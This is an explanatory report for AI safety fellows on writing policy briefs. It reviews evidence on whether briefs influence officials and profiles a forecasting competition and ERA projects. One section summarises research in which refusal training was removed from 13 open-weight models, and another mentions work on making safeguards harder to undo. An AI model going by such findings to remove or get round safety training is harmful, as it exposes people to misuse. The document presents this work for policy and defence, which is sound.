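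The supervisor advised fellows to pick projects with a definite reader, such as officials at one agency, and a realistic way to reach that reader. The supervisor also advised talking to a few such people early to learn what they would find useful, and often starts a project by sending a one- or two-page outline to about ten people. A commenter recommended going back to readers midway through the project to refine the ideas, and again at the end to get readers to use them. The commenter thought it wouldn't be crazy to spend half the project talking to people. For a full-time fellow with ten weeks, that would be about 200 hours, which would make it hard to also write a conference paper.

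The supervisor suggested shorter deliverables, such as policy memos, draft legislation or tools for officials, instead of the long paper or forum post that many fellows assume they have to produce. Getting this work to policymakers is a separate job, because policymakers seldom come across it by chance.

The supervisor allowed some exceptions. Fellows may reasonably do research to build their own expertise, even if nobody can use the result yet, or work on questions that governments will only ask later. The supervisor expected governments to become much more worried about AI at least once more, and thought officials might then have only a few weeks to decide what to do, which would be too short to start the research. In both cases a longer paper may be more useful than a brief, because the fellow doesn't yet know which official will need the work or for what decision.

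### Advice for an official with 15 minutes

The Swift Centre, a forecasting organisation, ran a competition in 2026 for people who wanted to practise writing policy advice. The centre's *Bridging the gap on AI safety policy* describes the intended reader as an official with 15 minutes to read a brief and 48 hours to make a recommendation. The organiser thinks most AI safety policy work gives this official little help because it reviews technical risks and then makes broad suggestions that avoid the difficult parts of implementation.

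Entrants received five forecasts, with the reasoning behind them, on the autonomy of AI agents, jobs in UK finance and IT, a possible crash in the AI market, autonomous weapons and biological threats. They had about five weeks to choose one and advise a political leader on how to respond. In its launch post, the Swift Centre promised a short template based on the advice that UK ministers receive. The template had space for the background, up to three options with their risks, costs and means of implementation, and a recommendation.

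The Swift Centre received 29 entries and published them on an open dashboard. The judges came from the UK and the US and had experience in fields such as national security, energy and AI policy. The organiser picked out four entries, which covered India's exposure to a crash in AI chips, British doctrine on autonomous weapons, offensive cyber capabilities, and deaths from disease outbreaks linked to language models. The Swift Centre planned to help the best entrants get their advice to decision-makers, but its announcement includes no example of an official using an entry. The competition is therefore better evidence that people can write such advice in about a month, from forecasts supplied by someone else, than that officials want it.

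The organiser also described eight stages of a government decision, from someone identifying a problem to officials carrying out the chosen policy. According to the organiser, most AI safety work goes into the first two, identifying problems and drawing attention to them. The organiser has had more success going straight to the later stages with finished advice or draft legislation, which leaves fewer chances for others to misunderstand or delay an idea. This is one person's experience, and skipping stages is easier for someone who already knows people in government than for most fellows.

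### Turning a finding into half a page

The SPAR and MATS study of refusals can show how a brief differs from a paper. The team's method of removing the refusal direction matters to governments because anyone can download and alter an open-weight model, one whose developer has published its files. The hypothetical outline below presents the finding to a ministry that assesses such models before release.

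| Part of the brief | Content |
|---|---|
| Decision | Should the ministry count a model's training to refuse harmful requests as a safeguard when the developer plans to publish the model's files? |
| Options | 1. Count it, which costs nothing but may give false reassurance. 2. Require developers to remove the refusals and test what the model can then do, which costs them time and needs an agreed test. 3. Block the release of the most capable models, which also keeps them from researchers and small firms. |
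| Evidence | Researchers removed most refusals from 13 open models with a simple change, and the models kept nearly all their other abilities. Hobbyists were publishing altered models within two months. |
| Recommendation | Choose option 2, and review the test after a year. |
| Uncertainty | The 13 models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer safeguards may be harder to remove. The researchers didn't measure whether anyone used an altered model to cause harm. |

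The outline leaves out the code, the results for each model, the analysis of adversarial suffixes and how the team found the direction. A researcher couldn't use it to repeat the experiment or judge whether the 13 models were a fair sample.

The brief also needs information that the paper doesn't contain. The fellow would have to find out whether the ministry has the power to require this test, who would run it and roughly what it would cost. This could easily take longer than writing the two pages, and the fellow would probably need to speak to officials. The recommendation is the fellow's own judgement, and someone more worried about catastrophic misuse could choose option 3 on the same evidence.

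### What trials of policy briefs have found

Most trials of policy briefs come from health and international development. Beynon, Chapoy and colleagues ran what they believed was the first, reported in *What Difference does a Policy Brief Make?* (2012). They emailed more than 75,000 people, mainly subscribers to development research newsletters, and 807 signed up. Three groups received a short brief on whether farming programs improve children's nutrition. One group's brief had no opinion piece, another's included one by a named expert, and the third's included the same piece credited to an unnamed researcher. A control group received a brief on another subject.

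The nutrition brief increased the share of readers with an opinion on the strength of the evidence by 11 to 27 percentage points, depending on the type of program. Readers who started without an opinion ended up with views closer to the research than those who started with one, most of whom kept their original view. Readers who began with the most favourable views of these programs tended to rate the brief more highly, even though it questioned the evidence for the programs.

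A week later, 60% of participants who had planned to tell someone about their brief said they had done so. Only 26% of those who had planned to read the full report had read it. A fellow should therefore put any important caveat in the brief itself. The nutrition groups weren't significantly more likely than the control group to have shared their brief or changed a policy by then.

These results are limited because only 233 people were still answering after three months, all the actions were self-reported, and most participants worked for aid organisations, charities or universities. The research behind the brief was also inconclusive, which left readers little to act on.

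Later reviewers have been fairly pessimistic about briefs. Nduku, Stevenson and colleagues (2025), in *What works to increase the use of evidence for policy decision-making*, examined 164 studies and concluded that briefs alone rarely change beliefs. Mohan and White (2025), in *Enhancing Policy Impact Through Knowledge Translation*, write that papers, conference talks and "even policy briefs" aren't enough to get research used. The UK Food Standards Agency's *Appendix B*, a table of ways to communicate evidence, labels briefs "non-effective".

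But these verdicts may rest on some of the same evidence, and much of the pessimism may come from one small experiment. Only 18 of the studies that Nduku and colleagues examined had a comparison group, and only seven of those measured whether policymakers used the evidence. Nduku and colleagues cite a single trial, on agriculture and nutrition, for their warning about readers with strong prior views, and it matches the one by Beynon and colleagues. The Food Standards Agency also defines a brief in almost the same words as that trial's report.

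Changing the style of a brief doesn't seem to help much. Dodson, Parks and colleagues (2024), in *Effectively communicating with local policymakers*, invited 7,950 elected local officials in the US to read a brief on how zoning rules could reduce obesity, and 331 finished the survey. Each official saw a standard version, one with stories, one that presented risks more clearly, or one with both changes. Overall, 42% said they were likely to use the information, and no version did significantly better than the others. Every official was given a brief, so the trial can't show whether any version worked.

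The brief's content may matter more. In the same survey, 92% of officials said local data was important in deciding what to work on, and those officials were much more likely to say they would use the brief. Nduku and colleagues found two studies suggesting that policymakers change their views more when they see how much results vary, how one result compares with others, and what a policy achieves for its cost. A brief on refusals could include the range of results across the 13 models, the estimated cost of a test, and an example from the official's own country.

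*In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) describes an experiment in which the researchers and an AI think tank emailed about 7,300 US state legislators in late 2021. Some legislators received a story, such as the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a facial recognition error. Others received expert information with a fact sheet, and a control group received basic information about the think tank. The stories increased engagement by 30% over the control message, and the expert information did about as well. Legislators in states that hadn't yet passed AI laws were more likely to respond.

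Schiff and Schiff measured engagement by link clicks, webinar sign-ups and webinar attendance, so the study doesn't show whether the emails affected any law. They also ran the experiment a year before ChatGPT came out. Legislators hear much more about AI now, so an email from a stranger may have more competition for their attention.

The strongest evidence that research can change policy comes from Brazil. *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) studied 1,818 mayors at a convention run by a national association of municipalities. The researchers randomly invited about half of them to a 45-minute session on research showing that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes. Those who attended received a printed policy brief at the end. The researchers checked 15 to 24 months later whether the municipalities were sending such letters. Attending raised the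 probability by 10 percentage points, and 32% of municipalities in the control group were sending them.

The mayors had also heard a speaker, at an event run by an organisation they trusted, so the effect can't be attributed to the brief alone. Only 38% of those invited came, so an invitation raised the probability of adoption by roughly 4 points. Reminder letters are also cheap and simple, and several trials had already tested them. Few proposals for regulating advanced AI have those advantages. Still, the result supports the supervisor's advice to plan the delivery. Presenting the findings to five interested officials and leaving them a brief is closer to what worked in Brazil than emailing a PDF to fifty.

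### Unknown authors, old briefs and private effects

An official has little reason to trust a brief from someone they have never heard of, so the author usually has to rely on the credibility of a host organisation or of a paper that supports the brief. Even a good host may not be enough. The Swift Centre organiser thinks a think tank's influence often depends more on its contacts than on its reports. The organiser gives the example of the UK's Centre for Policy Studies, which has far more influence when its friends in the Conservative Party are in government.

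Fillol, McSween-Cadieux and colleagues (2022), in *When the messenger is more important than the message*, tested whether a policy brief's apparent author affects how readers respond to it. People working on health policy in French-speaking Africa read the same brief on controlling infectious diseases, but it was attributed variously to a funder, a university or an international organisation, based either in Africa or in Europe or North America. Neither the type of organisation nor its location made a significant overall difference to how readers rated the brief or whether they expected to use it.

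Within the types, however, readers rated the brief lower when it came from an African university than from a European or North American one, but higher when it came from an African funder than from a foreign one. A fellow with a choice of hosts should probably ask which one the intended reader trusts, since it may not be the most famous.

A fellow can base a brief on other people's research. The nutrition brief summarised an existing research review, and a fellow could do the same with published work on AI. That would leave more time for developing options and talking to officials, though the fellow would finish without an original research result.

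Briefs also go out of date quickly. A brief on a particular decision loses most of its value once the official has decided, and new models can make its evidence outdated before then. But papers often arrive too late to be useful. *Guidelines and recommendations for preparing policy briefs from research into policy-making* lists lateness among policymakers' common complaints about scientific advice, along with being unrealistic and hard to understand. A two-page brief is at least quick to revise. To prepare for the sudden burst of government interest that the ERA supervisor expected, a fellow could keep a longer analysis up to date and write the brief once officials start asking questions.

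A successful brief may also leave the fellow with nothing to show an employer. Beynon and colleagues suggest that people with influence in central government may absorb a brief's contents and repeat them in meetings without remembering where they came from. The fellow may never learn that the brief was used, and an official who does remember it may not be free to say so.

Publishing the brief solves part of this problem. UK parliamentary committees generally publish the written evidence they accept, with the author's name, so a submission gives the fellow a public document even if nobody acts on it. The Swift Centre also hoped to introduce its best entrants to organisations looking for policy advisers. A clear brief is a direct sample of the work a policy job involves. It is less likely to impress a machine learning lab or a PhD admissions committee, which will probably look for papers.

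### Two projects from ERA

ERA's *Alumni outcomes* features Claire Dennis, whose policy report was an early step in her AI governance career. During her 2023 fellowship, she and collaborators from the Simon Institute and UN University wrote a report on what role the UN could play in governing foundation models. Her collaborators gave the report some of the standing that a new author lacks.

Dennis then pursued opportunities with the UN and the US government, co-wrote a paper on international AI governance and became a research scholar at GovAI. She now works on AI governance at Microsoft. She describes the fellowship as a turning point, but she already had a master's degree in public affairs from Princeton and had represented the university at the COP27 climate conference, so the report alone can't explain her career. ERA describes her later career but doesn't mention any decision that the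 report influenced.

The other project produced a technical paper, *Deep Ignorance* (2025), which tests whether removing text about dangerous biology from an open-weight model's training data makes the model's safeguards harder to undo. Such filtering is a possible answer to the weakness in the outline above. A 2025 fellow says ERA had a big effect on the project and on how the team publicised it. Advice from a research manager, visiting speakers and other fellows persuaded this fellow to focus on getting the work to people at the companies building the most advanced models.

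ERA chose both accounts to show the program at its best, so they can't be used to judge how often fellows manage this. The *Deep Ignorance* team followed much the same advice as the supervisor gave in 2024, but didn't switch to a brief. Their intended readers decide how companies train models and can judge the experiments themselves, so a full paper probably suited those readers better than a two-page brief would have.
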